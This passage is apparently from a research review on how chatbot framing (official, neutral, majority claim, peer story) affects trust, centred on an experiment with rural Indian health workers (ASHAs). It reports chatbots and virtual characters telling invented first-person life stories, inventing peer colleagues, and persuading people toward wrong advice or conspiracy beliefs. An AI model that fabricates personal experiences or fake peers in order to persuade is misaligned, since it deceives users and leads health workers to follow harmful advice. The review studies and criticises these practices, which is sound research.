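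These differences may cancel out across studies. A 2022 meta-analysis of 50 studies with 13,113 participants found no significant difference between stories and statistics overall, although stories did better in health messages that encouraged prevention.

### Virtual characters with a human past

Some designers have given software its own life story. In an experiment by Bickmore, Schulman and Yin, 26 adults aged 54 to 67 talked about exercise with an animated computer counsellor each day for an average of about four weeks. The counsellor also told stories. Half the participants heard them as events in its own life, and the other half heard almost the same words about a friend who was also an exercise counsellor.

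One group heard the computer counsellor tell stories in the first person, and the other heard it tell stories about a friend. The first group enjoyed the stories more and was more likely to talk to the counsellor on any given day. This group did not rate the counsellor as significantly more dishonest, although a computer character could not have lived the life it described. The friend was also fictional, so neither group heard true stories, and the experiment can't show whether people would think better of a counsellor that told the truth.

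The participants who heard about the friend walked significantly more, even though they enjoyed the stories less and used the system less. The researchers suggest that a more entertaining, lifelike counsellor may have seemed less serious. With only 13 people in each group, a few keen walkers could also have affected the result.

Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues (2016) followed this up in *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?* with 60 people, who each exchanged stories with two virtual characters. One character described his own experiences and the other an acquaintance's. Participants rated the first as more trustworthy (3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.55) and felt they had revealed more about themselves to him. On the main rapport scale, he scored higher only when he claimed a human past, and not when he talked about life as a computer character, for example by mentioning that he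 kept logs of his conversations with celebrities.

Participants rated 30 personality traits, including trustworthiness, and with so many tests a few significant results are likely to occur by chance. Neither character gave advice, so the higher rating doesn't mean anyone would have relied on him more.

### Personal stories in donation dialogues

Before chatbots could write fluent stories, researchers gave them sentences written by people. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 790 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie, which asked them to donate some or all of their $2 payment to Save the Children. Jessie drew on earlier conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to donate.

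The chatbot Jessie could use seven kinds of appeal, including facts about the charity, emotional appeals and personal stories. In one personal story, the speaker and a brother had replaced birthday gifts. A human persuader had supplied the story, so it might have been true when that person typed it, but it was false when Jessie repeated it.

About 45% of participants donated, compared with 54% in the earlier conversations between people. The experiment can't show how much the personal stories contributed, because Jessie made its appeals in a fixed order, with the personal story last, and stopped persuading as soon as someone agreed to donate. The people who reached the story had already resisted the other appeals, so a low donation rate among them would not mean the story was weak.

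The experiment tested whether calling the chatbot "Jessie (bot)" instead of "Jessie" affected donations. Around a third of participants thought they were talking to a person, whichever name they saw. Their odds of donating were about 1.6 times those of other participants. Shi and colleagues could not assign this belief at random, and people who enjoyed the conversation may have been both more generous and more likely to think Jessie was human.

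### Peer stories written by language models

Quan and colleagues built a system that writes a new peer story for each reader. Readers first describe a health habit they want to change, what gets in the way and why the change matters. A language model then identifies the kind of support the reader needs, chooses a strategy and writes a first-person story of 300 to 375 words. The strategy usually comes from a list of 36 that the researchers drew from the literature. For example, someone who keeps giving up on daily walks might read about a narrator who made a rule of never missing two days in a row.

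In the test, 31 people aged 61 to 82 each read two stories written for them and two fixed ones, with and without humour. The personalised stories seemed more relatable and relevant, especially to readers who cared less for humour. But both fixed stories were about diet, so a reader who wanted to walk more was comparing a story about walking with one about food. Almost any story on the right subject might have done better, whoever narrated it. The study measured only ratings and preferences, not whether anyone changed a habit.

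In political conversations, storytelling has been less persuasive than facts and evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which language models tried to persuade people using one of eight strategies, including storytelling. Models that concentrated on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, 2.3 more than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling gained at most 1.4 points over the same baseline, which was the gain from the second-best strategy. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

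A model can also use the user's own story. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a language model. The analysis of its strategies covered participants who changed their minds, who rated its use of personal stories as persuasive 50% of the time, compared with 34% for logical arguments. The model drew on experiences the participants had shared with it, so it did not need to invent a peer.

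None of these three studies tested whether stories make people follow wrong advice, but a related experiment suggests that this is worth testing. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also read an explanation written by a language model. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

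Marusich and colleagues call these explanations "narrative" because they are in continuous prose, but they contain no peers. If a peer story increased reliance, some of the effect might therefore come from the fluent text around the advice. A fair test would compare the story with an equally long explanation that mentions nobody. Wadhwa and colleagues included wrong answers in their comparison among ASHAs, but they wrote the peer messages themselves and kept them to about a sentence.

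### Real, composite and invented peers

A real peer did what the story describes. If Radhika exists and works nearby, an ASHA can ask her what happened, and Radhika can object if the chatbot gets it wrong. A composite peer combines the experiences of several people. For example, a health department might interview 30 ASHAs and write a story that pairs one woman's problem with another's solution. Both parts would be true, but the story would not be evidence that the solution works for that problem.

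The ASHAs in Wadhwa and colleagues' messages were invented, as the researchers told participants at the end of each session. A story about an invented peer can still explain a useful method, but the peer's success is no evidence that the method works. In Quan and colleagues' system, the instructions required every story to end in partial but meaningful progress, whichever strategy the model had chosen. Many of the strategies had support in earlier research, but readers could not tell this from the narrator's success. They might also have taken that success as a sign of what was possible for people like them, since the researchers presented the stories as posts by older adults in online communities.

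A language model can also tailor the peer in a story to the user. In the experiments in *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, participants wrote about something that had happened to them. In some conditions, ChatGPT read each account and was told to "write a story from your own life" that the participant would empathise with. A charity that wants a real testimonial has to choose among the people who agreed to give one, but a model can invent a narrator with the same illness, job and family troubles as the reader, even if no such person has ever tried the advice.

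It is unclear how much matching the peer to the user adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models information about the user increased their effect on political opinions by only 0.43 percentage points. The models used that information to personalise arguments, though, and a well-matched peer may have a different effect.

Models can also invent as many peers as a deployer wants. An ASHA who knows that one story is weak evidence may reasonably give more weight to ten, each about a different colleague who made the same choice. In the calculation above, ten real and independent colleagues would raise the probability that the choice was right from 50% to 98%, while ten invented ones would leave it at 50%. The ASHA could not tell from the stories alone whether the colleagues were real.

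## A direct comparison of the framings among Indian health workers

The four versions of the BCG answer come from an experiment that compared the framings. Wadhwa and colleagues met 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan, in north-western India, over two weeks in August 2024. The women were 41 on average, had about 15 years' experience in the job, and had never used a chatbot built on a large language model. The researchers met each woman separately because quieter women had fallen silent in group sessions during a pilot study.

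### Two preferences and four decisions

Each ASHA saw mock-ups of two chatbots side by side and said which she preferred, then chose between the other two. A mock-up was a static picture showing the chatbot's name, profile picture, welcome message, a short prompt and a sample answer. This produced 122 choices, and each framing appeared in 61 of them.

Each health worker then read four exchanges in which a chatbot answered a question, and said whether she would follow each answer. Two of the questions were clear, meaning a protocol settles them, such as when to give the BCG vaccine. The other two were contested, meaning a protocol exists but family pressure, distance or shortages often make it hard to follow, as when a family resists a birth in a health facility. The researchers wrote five questions of each kind, with right and wrong answers in all four framings. The women made 244 decisions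 in total, about half of them on wrong answers. A 25-minute interview followed the four exchanges.

An answer counted as "right" if it matched the protocol. In contested cases, an experienced worker might have good reasons to depart from it. One ASHA said she sometimes can't press a family because it is so aggressive about its choice. Sehgal and colleagues, who studied ASHAs in the same state, count a woman's informed refusal of contraception as a legitimate outcome of counselling. In the birth example, however, the mother herself wants to go to the facility, so respect for her choice favours the protocol.

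### The version they liked best

The peer story won 53 of its 61 comparisons, the majority claim 36, the neutral version 22 and the official version 11. The published percentages imply the following scores for each pair.

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| Peer story against majority claim | 16–3 |
| Peer story against neutral | 19–3 |
| Peer story against official | 18–2 |
| Majority claim against neutral | 20–0 |
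| Majority claim against official | 13–9 |
| Neutral against official | 19–0 |

Wadhwa and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single strength and predicts every pairing from the two strengths. Compared with the neutral version, the odds of winning were about 7.5 times as high for the peer story, 2.1 times for the majority claim and 0.46 times for the official version. These ratios are only a rough summary, although the peer story's lead is clear without the model. The model predicts that the majority claim would beat the neutral version about two-thirds of the time, but it won all 20 comparisons. Against the official version, the predicted share was about 80%, but the majority claim won only 13 of 22.

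In the interviews, many ASHAs said they usually take questions to another ASHA first. The supervisor may be several kilometres away, and the phone signal is often poor. These ASHAs found the official version long and bureaucratic, and one said it felt "like it was checking me instead of helping me". A newer ASHA leaned towards the department's guidelines because she did not yet know her colleagues, but differences by experience were not statistically significant.

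If the women were trying to please their visitors, as participants often do, that probably helped the official version. Several of the ASHAs whom Sehgal and colleagues interviewed seemed to think a government body was evaluating them. If the women in this experiment thought so too, they were still willing to reject the official version.

### The answers they said they would follow

The table shows how often ASHAs said they would follow each kind of answer. Wadhwa and colleagues published percentages, so the counts are reconstructed as the smallest whole numbers that produce those percentages. They add up to 122 decisions for each kind of question. For the clear questions, they also reproduce the published odds ratio of 3.90 between right and wrong answers. The exact 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the counts.

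| Framing | Questions | Wrong answers followed | 95% interval | Right answers followed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Clear | 1 of 11 (9%) | 0.2–41% | 19 of 21 (90%) | 70–99% |
| | Contested | 1 of 14 (7%) | 0.2–34% | 16 of 18 (89%) | 65–99% |
| Neutral | Clear | 10 of 18 (56%) | 31–78% | 9 of 11 (82%) | 48–98% |
| | Contested | 8 of 15 (53%) | 27–79% | 12 of 14 (86%) | 57–98% |
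| Majority claim | Clear | 8 of 14 (57%) | 29–82% | 13 of 15 (87%) | 60–98% |
| | Contested | 12 of 15 (80%) | 52–96% | 10 of 14 (71%) | 42–92% |
| Peer story | Clear | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68–99% | 9 of 12 (75%) | 43–95% |
| | Contested | 16 of 16 (100%) | 79–100% | 15 of 16 (94%) | 70–99.8% |

ASHAs judged the chatbot's answers best with the official version, although they liked it least. They followed most right answers and almost no wrong ones, so calibrated trust (the rate of following right answers minus the rate of following wrong ones) was above 81 points for both kinds of question. With the peer story, they followed nearly every answer, right or wrong, and calibrated trust was slightly below zero.

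The intervals are wide, and one more "yes" would have doubled the official version's rate for clear questions. A true rate of 40% would not be surprising. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed between two framings if both had the same underlying rate. The p-values below are for wrong answers and treat every decision as independent.

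| Wrong answers followed | Clear | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Official against peer story | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Official against majority claim | 0.033 | 0.0001 |
| Official against neutral | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Peer story against neutral | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Peer story against majority claim | 0.042 | 0.10 |
| Majority claim against neutral | 1.0 | 0.25 |

With twelve comparisons, one or two p-values could easily fall below 0.05 by chance. Four comparisons remain significant after Holm's method, a standard correction for this. The official version differs from the peer story for both kinds of question. For contested questions, the official version also differs from the majority claim, and the peer story differs from the neutral version. The gap between the official version and the peer story is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

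The official version's advantage over a plain answer is less certain, but it matters more to a health department with no plans to use peer stories. Neither of the two comparisons is statistically significant after the correction. When the two are combined, ASHAs followed 2 of 25 wrong answers with the official version and 18 of 33 with the neutral one (p < 0.001). But the combined test assumes 58 independent decisions, and there were probably fewer. For each kind of question, ASHAs made 29 decisions about the neutral version, 29 about the majority claim, 32 about the peer story and 32 about the official version. The identical totals suggest that each woman saw the same two framings both times. If so, a sceptical woman who happened to get the official version would have lowered its rate of followed wrong answers for both kinds of question.

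The experiment was also too small to detect moderate differences. With about 15 wrong answers per framing, it could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 45 percentage points or more. The similar rates for the majority claim and the neutral version on clear questions therefore don't show that "84% ASHAs" has no effect.

ASHAs who saw the official version followed about nine in ten of its right answers, and no difference between framings is statistically significant for right answers. This rules out some simple explanations for the official version's result. If "must" had provoked reactance, or if ASHAs had distrusted the department, they should have rejected the right answers too.

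These rates apply only to answers that ASHAs have already read. Because they disliked the official version, they might consult it less. Suppose they ask the peer chatbot 1,000 questions and the official one 500, and both chatbots are right 90% of the time. At the rates in the table, with clear and contested questions combined, they would follow about 771 right answers and 94 wrong ones from the peer chatbot, and about 404 right and 4 wrong from the official one. The peer chatbot would do more good overall if the harm from following a wrong answer were less than about four times the benefit from following a right one. A wrong answer about a dose or a referral could easily do more harm than that.

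### Errors in the published figures

In the paper's text, ASHAs followed 96.9% of the peer story's right answers on contested questions, but its table gives 93.8%. The table is probably correct, because 96.9% is the figure for clear and contested questions combined (31 of 32), which seems to have been put in the text by mistake. The text also has overall calibrated trust dropping from 23.8 points on clear questions to 26.0 on contested ones, but the counts show that these two figures are swapped.

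A more serious error is that Wadhwa and colleagues report the same regression coefficients, to two decimal places, for clear and contested questions, although these coefficients describe only the clear ones. On wrong answers, for example, the official version's coefficient against the neutral baseline is −2.53 in both cases. This coefficient is a difference in log odds. Calculated from the counts, it is ln(1/10) − ln(10/8) = −2.53 for clear questions, but ln(1/13) − ln(8/7) = −2.70 for contested ones. The peer story's coefficient for contested questions can't be 1.97, as published, because ASHAs followed all 16 wrong answers, which makes the odds infinite.

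The counts give only weak support to the paper's claim that framing mattered more when questions were contested. ASHAs followed 18 of 20 wrong peer answers on clear questions and 16 of 16 on contested ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.49). For the majority claim, the rise from 57% to 80% is larger but also not significant (p = 0.25). The paper reports that the majority claim's calibration worsened significantly under ambiguity (p = 0.045), but a simple regression on the counts gives a p-value of around 0.1. The official version's rate falls from 9.1% to 7.1% in the table, with each figure based on a single "yes", but one passage describes the rate as rising.

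Right and wrong answers were also unevenly split between the framings. On clear questions, ASHAs saw 21 right and 11 wrong answers from the official version, but 12 right and 20 wrong from the peer-story version. This could have happened by chance. It distorts overall trust, but doesn't bias the separate rates for right and wrong answers. Overall trust in the official version was 62.5%, but would have been only about 50% if ASHAs had seen equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

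The mix of questions may be a bigger problem. Some errors are easier to spot than others, and each set had only five questions. If the 11 wrong official answers included more of the obvious errors, the official version would look better than it was. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the distribution as comparable across chatbots, but they don't publish results for each question. Only an extreme imbalance in both sets of questions could explain the whole gap between 2 of 25 and 34 of 36. An imbalance could more easily explain part of the difference between the official and neutral versions.

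### Whether a formal tone makes people pause

Wadhwa and colleagues believe the official version worked by interrupting routine. Its bureaucratic style was unlike ordinary conversation, so ASHAs slowed down and compared the advice with what they knew. One said she already knew the right answer, but when it came "in that official style I slowed down and compared".

The researchers did not record how long the women took to decide. The interviews came after the decisions, when a woman who had caught an error might naturally describe herself as careful. The researchers don't report how many women mentioned pausing, although they dropped any theme based on only one woman's account.

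A similar idea, that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully, has failed repeated tests. Psychologists once believed this because an early experiment found that an unclear font helped people solve maths problems with a tempting wrong answer. Meyer and Frederick, in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the fonts slowed people slightly but did not help them solve the problems. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, brought the total to 18 studies and estimated an effect of −0.01 of a standard deviation. In one of their experiments, however, telling people to pay attention and reflect substantially improved their answers to verbal problems.

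People can evidently slow down without checking anything. An official tone might still do more than an awkward font because, unlike a font, it has a meaning and can remind people of something specific rather than just make them pause. One ASHA said the official version reminded her of her training days and of her duty to keep counselling families even when she expected them to refuse.

A reminder could help workers who know the right answer but don't use it. Sehgal and colleagues arranged a simulated phone call in which a woman with a nine-month-old baby asked an ASHA whether another pregnancy so soon could be harmful. The ASHA said no, and repeated it when the caller asked again. Yet in an interview shortly afterwards, she correctly described the risks of closely spaced pregnancies. A chatbot that mentioned guidelines might have brought this kind of knowledge to mind when a neutral one might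 not have.

### What a trained worker can check

Another explanation is that the official version's errors were easier to catch because they were false claims about something ASHAs had studied. In the wrong official answer about the resisting family, Rajasthan's Health Department advises ASHAs not to insist further if the family refuses. One ASHA told Sehgal and colleagues that she had been trained to do the opposite and go back "a second time, third time". She could recognise the answer as false without thinking harder than usual.

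The wrong peer answer is about an ASHA at the same health centre who stopped counselling when a family resisted. Even a well-trained reader can't tell whether this happened. The story could also be true and the advice still bad, since some colleagues do stop. She only needs to know the guideline to reject the official answer, but to reject the peer's example she has to decide that a colleague made a mistake, which may feel disloyal.

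This explains the difference between the official version and the peer story well, but not the difference between the official and neutral versions. The neutral wrong answer told the ASHA to stop persuading the family, which contradicts her training just as plainly, so she should have been able to check it too. Perhaps she was more likely to compare the answer with her training when it mentioned guidelines, in which case the reminder and the checkable claim worked together.

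An official claim can also override what people remember. One ASHA read in the peer version that a baby who misses the MR vaccine (against measles and rubella) at nine months should not be given it later. She had never heard of this rule, but because a colleague had apparently given the same advice, she thought it might be an update she had not been trained on. The Health Department is a more likely source of updates than a colleague, so the official version should have made ASHAs think this even more often. The low counts suggest that it rarely did, at least for these questions. If a policy had changed recently, ASHAs would have no training to compare with the answer and might readily accept an official error.

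Checking also helps only if people's existing beliefs are right. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a headache. One chatbot in each pair followed clinical guidelines, and the other recommended a treatment that local doctors often prescribe against the guidelines, such as antibiotics for a cold. On at least two of the three illnesses, 54 people preferred the chatbot that departed from the guidelines. Many compared the advice with their own doctors' habits, which led them away from the right answer.

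In a second group of 100, 85 preferred the guideline advice once the chatbot briefly acknowledged the usual treatment and explained when it was unsuitable. Some still preferred the other chatbot because its brief, decisive advice sounded like their own doctor's, and one asked how patients could judge a doctor's advice at all. The chatbots were designed to differ in treatment and explanation, not tone, so this was not a test of directive wording. But it suggests that an official tone that reminds an ASHA of her training could by itself persuade a patient without that training.

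### Why ASHAs believed the peer story

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that, on clear questions, a friendly voice felt like a colleague confirming what the ASHA already knew. One woman said she gave "a quick yes" because the chatbot had confirmed something she did every day. This explanation makes sense only for right answers, since a wrong answer would contradict what she does every day. For wrong answers, either many of the women did not know the right answers to these supposedly clear questions, or they barely read the advice once they saw where it came from. The experiment didn't ask for their own answers first, so we can't tell which.

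For contested questions, some ASHAs treated the story as evidence. One said that if another ASHA in the area did something, it must be right, because that ASHA knew what happened in "our kind of village". This was the same newer worker who had leaned towards the department's guidelines because she didn't know her colleagues personally, yet here she relied on a colleague's story.

Wadhwa and colleagues call this reliance on peers situated trust, a habit that usually serves ASHAs well. They learn from experience that colleagues often know better than the people who write protocols which steps are practical and which referrals will go through. The habit becomes dangerous when a chatbot imitates a colleague, because the chatbot doesn't have to face the ASHA the next day if its advice turns out badly. The researchers call the result "overreliance", without implying that the women are incompetent.

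How reasonable the habit is depends on what the ASHA already believes. Suppose a colleague picks the right option with probability r. If an ASHA thinks the two options are equally likely to be right, she should follow the colleague whenever r is above 50%. If she is already 90% sure that the colleague's option is wrong, the odds in its favour start at 1 to 9, and the colleague's choice multiplies them by r/(1 − r). She should change her mind only if that factor is above 9, which means r must be above 90%. Situated trust therefore explains the answers to the contested questions well, because the ASHAs were unsure about them. It explains less well why they also followed 18 of 20 wrong answers about the vaccination schedule, if they knew the schedule.

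The peer story's warm tone may have helped, since some women said it had put them at ease. But warmth did not increase reliance in *Personalized to Persuade*, where the most persuasive assistant was a neutral one that did not tailor its replies. Warmth alone is therefore unlikely to explain the story's effect. The claim that a colleague had done the same thing probably mattered more, though the two studies differed in their participants, task and kind of warmth.

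### Emblem, name and wording changed together

This experiment cannot show which of the official version's features (its emblem, name, reference to guidelines or directive wording) reduced overreliance. The emblem is not the most likely cause, because logos had little effect on trust in Recchia and colleagues' cancer tool. The reference to guidelines appeared in the answer, and an ASHA had to read it to reach the advice.

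The peer chatbot also differed from the others in several ways at once. It was called ASHA-Friend-Bot, its picture showed an ASHA holding a testimony card, and its answers described what a colleague had done. In the neutral answer about the resisting family, the chatbot told the ASHA what to do, while the peer version only reported what someone else had done. An ASHA who was asked whether she would follow the peer version's advice therefore had to infer what that advice was.

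Testing several cues together can hide their separate effects. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared text with and without a set of persuasive cues that included urgency, authority and social proof. Among its highly educated participants, average trust was 3.90 with the cues and 3.97 without them. The ASHAs' decisions suggest that authority makes people more careful and social proof makes them less careful. If so, the two effects could cancel out in a test that combines them.

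The ASHAs also made their decisions about pictures, with no family waiting and no supervisor to answer to. A peer voice might lose its appeal once it sounded scripted, and ASHAs might stop noticing an official voice. The results come from experienced workers in one part of Rajasthan, and no larger experiment has yet replicated them.

### How to separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary the tone and the stated source separately. The simplest version would have four answers: plain or formal wording, each with or without the phrase "according to Health Department guidelines". Two more answers would be peer stories, one ordinary and one in which the colleague says what the guidelines require. All six would use the same robot picture and name, and researchers could test the emblem by adding it to the plain answer. The explanations predict different changes in how often people follow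 wrong answers.

| Change | If a formal tone makes people pause | If people check claims about guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Make the wording formal but name no source | Fewer wrong answers followed | No change |
| Name the department but keep the wording plain | No change | Fewer wrong answers followed |
| Have the colleague in the story cite the guidelines | No change | Fewer wrong answers followed |

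Reading times would be a second test. If formality makes ASHAs pause, they should take longer over every formal answer, right or wrong. If they are checking claims against their training, they should slow down mainly on false ones. Researchers could also add a plain answer with an instruction to compare it with their training before deciding. If that worked as well as the official version, a department could get the benefit without a tone its workers dislike.

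Half of the questions should cover subjects ASHAs have studied, and half should cover new guidance they have not yet seen. If the official version's advantage depends on their training, that advantage should disappear for the new guidance, and the official version may lead them to accept more errors than a plain answer does. Each ASHA should answer every question herself before she sees the chatbot's answer. That would show whether she knew the schedule and abandoned it because of Radhika, or never knew it.

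Every question should appear equally often in each version, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The ASHAs should also answer on their own phones, so that they aren't trying to please a visitor. The researchers would need about 95 wrong-answer decisions for each version, each from a different woman, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of wrong answers followed, from 55% to 35%. The original experiment had between 11 and 20.

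## Conditions under which the cues matter more or less

Two findings about official framing seem to conflict. Some early users of GOV.UK Chat dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, but ASHAs caught far more errors when a chatbot cited Health Department guidelines. One explanation is that the ASHAs knew the rules, while most people who ask about tax have nothing to compare an official answer with.

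### The user's own knowledge

Official framing could make people more willing to accept an answer and also more likely to compare it with what they know. A simple model shows what would follow. Let k be the probability that a user knows enough to recognise an error, c the probability that she uses that knowledge to check the answer, and t the probability that she follows an answer in which she has found no error. Then:

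share of wrong answers followed = t × (1 − k × c)

The table uses invented numbers, in which official framing raises t from 0.8 to 0.9 and c from 0.4 to 0.9.

| Probability that the user knows enough (k) | Wrong answers followed, plain framing | Wrong answers followed, official framing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 17% |

The same framing leads to more mistakes among people who know nothing about the subject and far fewer among people who know it well, so both findings could be true.

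The ASHAs' decisions fit this explanation only if knowledge was very widespread. They followed 90% of the official version's right answers and 8% of its wrong ones. If 90% is a fair estimate of t, then k × c was about 0.91, so they must have known enough to spot the error at least 91% of the time. (They saw only 25 wrong official answers, so the true figure could be as low as 71%.) For the neutral version, the same calculation gives a k × c of only 0.35. Knowledge may have been necessary, but it doesn't explain this gap, because the researchers assigned framings at random and ASHAs should have known about as much in both cases. The official version must therefore have made them about 2.6 times as likely to use what they knew.

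In interviews, one veteran ASHA told Wadhwa and colleagues there was "nothing in these tasks that I haven't seen first-hand", while others admitted they had been unsure. More experienced and better-educated ASHAs tended to follow fewer wrong answers, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

Knowledge was also far from the only difference between the two groups.

| | GOV.UK Chat users | ASHAs |
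|---|---|---|
| What researchers recorded | Opinions in surveys and user tests | Decisions about right and wrong answers |
| Comparison | No version without the brand | Four framings, assigned at random |
| Where the official cue appeared | On the product as a whole | In each answer, as a claim about guidelines |
| Common type of error | Something missing | Advice against the protocol |
| Relationship to the institution | Members of the public | Workers whom the health system trains and supervises |

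Any of these could matter as much as knowledge. Even an expert might not notice that an answer leaves out a condition for a benefit, because the answer contradicts nothing they know, whereas advice to stop counselling a family contradicts an ASHA's training. Someone may also tell the Government Digital Service that GOV.UK is bound to be right and still reject an answer they know is wrong. It is therefore conjecture that knowledge explains the difference. Researchers could test it by showing benefits advisers and members of the public the same right and wrong answers, with and without official framing.

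People may also misjudge whether they know enough. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and half of these answers were right. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots before choosing. The table converts the study's estimates into odds. A figure of 2 would mean that people one standard deviation higher on the measure had twice the odds of choosing the correct answer.

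| Measure | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated familiarity with the topic | 1.42 | 0.64 |
| Self-rated knowledge of AI and chatbots | 0.86 (not significant) | 1.51 |
| Trust in chatbots | 1.72 | 0.69 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.21 | 2.48 |

People who felt familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. This may be because the researchers chose wrong answers that are common in search results, such as naming a mosquito as the deadliest man-eating animal. Someone who had read a little about the topic could easily have seen the mistake before. People who knew about chatbots did better when the answer was wrong. These are correlations, but they suggest that the GOV.UK Chat users who expected to spot any errors may have been overconfident.

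### Ambiguity of the question

Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment only weakly supports their claim that framing mattered more when the right course of action was contested, because their counts differed little between clear and contested questions. The contested questions also covered different subjects from the clear ones, so even a larger gap would not have shown that ambiguity was the cause.

Their distinction between two kinds of ambiguity may be more useful. A health worker may not know the rule, or she may know it but doubt that she can follow it, which they call ambiguity of feasibility. In the second case, a colleague may be a better guide than the department.

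If official framing works by reminding people of rules, it should do little good when no rule applies, although nobody has tested this. For example, one ASHA described a Muslim woman who hesitated to have a COVID-19 vaccine because of rumours that Hindu nurses were adding something that caused infertility. The training handbook did not cover this, and the ASHA wanted to ask a colleague.

In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. They were therefore poor judges of which questions it would get wrong. They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had just rejected the chatbot's answer.

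### Prior trust in the source

*AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments in Germany on how people judge a chatbot's advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. In the first, 508 people read a conversation with a chatbot called ChatAI, and a random half also read a disclaimer about its data. After allowing for other factors, people's attitudes to chatbots explained about 23% of the variation in how trustworthy they found ChatAI, while the disclaimer explained about 0.5%.

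Yazan and colleagues' table shows that people who trusted the chatbot answered more accurately when it was right and less accurately when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out across all the questions, so trust had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

This evidence is correlational, and both teams asked participants about trust or attitudes after they had seen the chatbot's answers, which may have influenced their responses. It also concerns how trusting people are in general, not whether a cue works better on people who already trust the institution. Surveys in Germany and China gave different results on that question.

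### Ease of checking

The links that the Government Digital Service added to GOV.UK Chat's answers help only if people use them. Yazan and colleagues made checking very easy by putting a search button on every page, and tracked which sites participants visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that other factors did not explain, so whether someone checked depended mostly on the person and hardly at all on the question. Whether the chatbot was right did not affect whether people checked.

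People who trusted chatbots more were far less likely to check information on an ordinary website. Each increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with odds of visiting one that were about one-fifteenth as high. Easy checking may therefore be least useful to the people who rely on the chatbot most, although this evidence is also correlational.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites was not associated with better answers. That result probably understates the value of checking, because the researchers deliberately wrote questions on which online sources conflict. People who consulted other AI tools answered more accurately, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way to verify answers. But individuals did no better on questions where they used these tools more than usual, so perhaps the people who used them were better at this kind of task.

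In the experimental part of the study, half of the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, whose answers opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when sources conflict. However, warmth had almost the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right (odds 1.9 times as high, p = 0.057), so it may make people agree more often whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Warmth did not significantly change accuracy or how much people checked.

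Most chatbot users say they check answers at least sometimes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025. Only 14 said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reading the sources the chatbot gave. In separate interviews with eight users, one said she would probably skip the sources if she was in a rush. Checking is harder for an ASHA between home visits with a poor phone signal than it was for any of these participants.

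### Strength of the argument

When a message contains a developed argument, its stated author seems to matter little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written messages about public policies, labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a person, or unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

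In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. The researchers randomly described the model as an AI tool or a human expert, and also varied whether it used a human-like conversational tone. Participants became less confident in their beliefs in every condition, and the researchers found no significant differences between conditions.

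*Just the Facts* (2026) reports that an AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when it disclosed that it was trying to persuade, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, when its replies were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. The effect fell substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments.

People who judge a message by its arguments can still be misled, because a selection of true facts can support a false conclusion. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Even when instructed to give accurate information, the AI increased belief by 4.6 points when it argued for the theory and reduced belief by 11.0 points when it argued against it.

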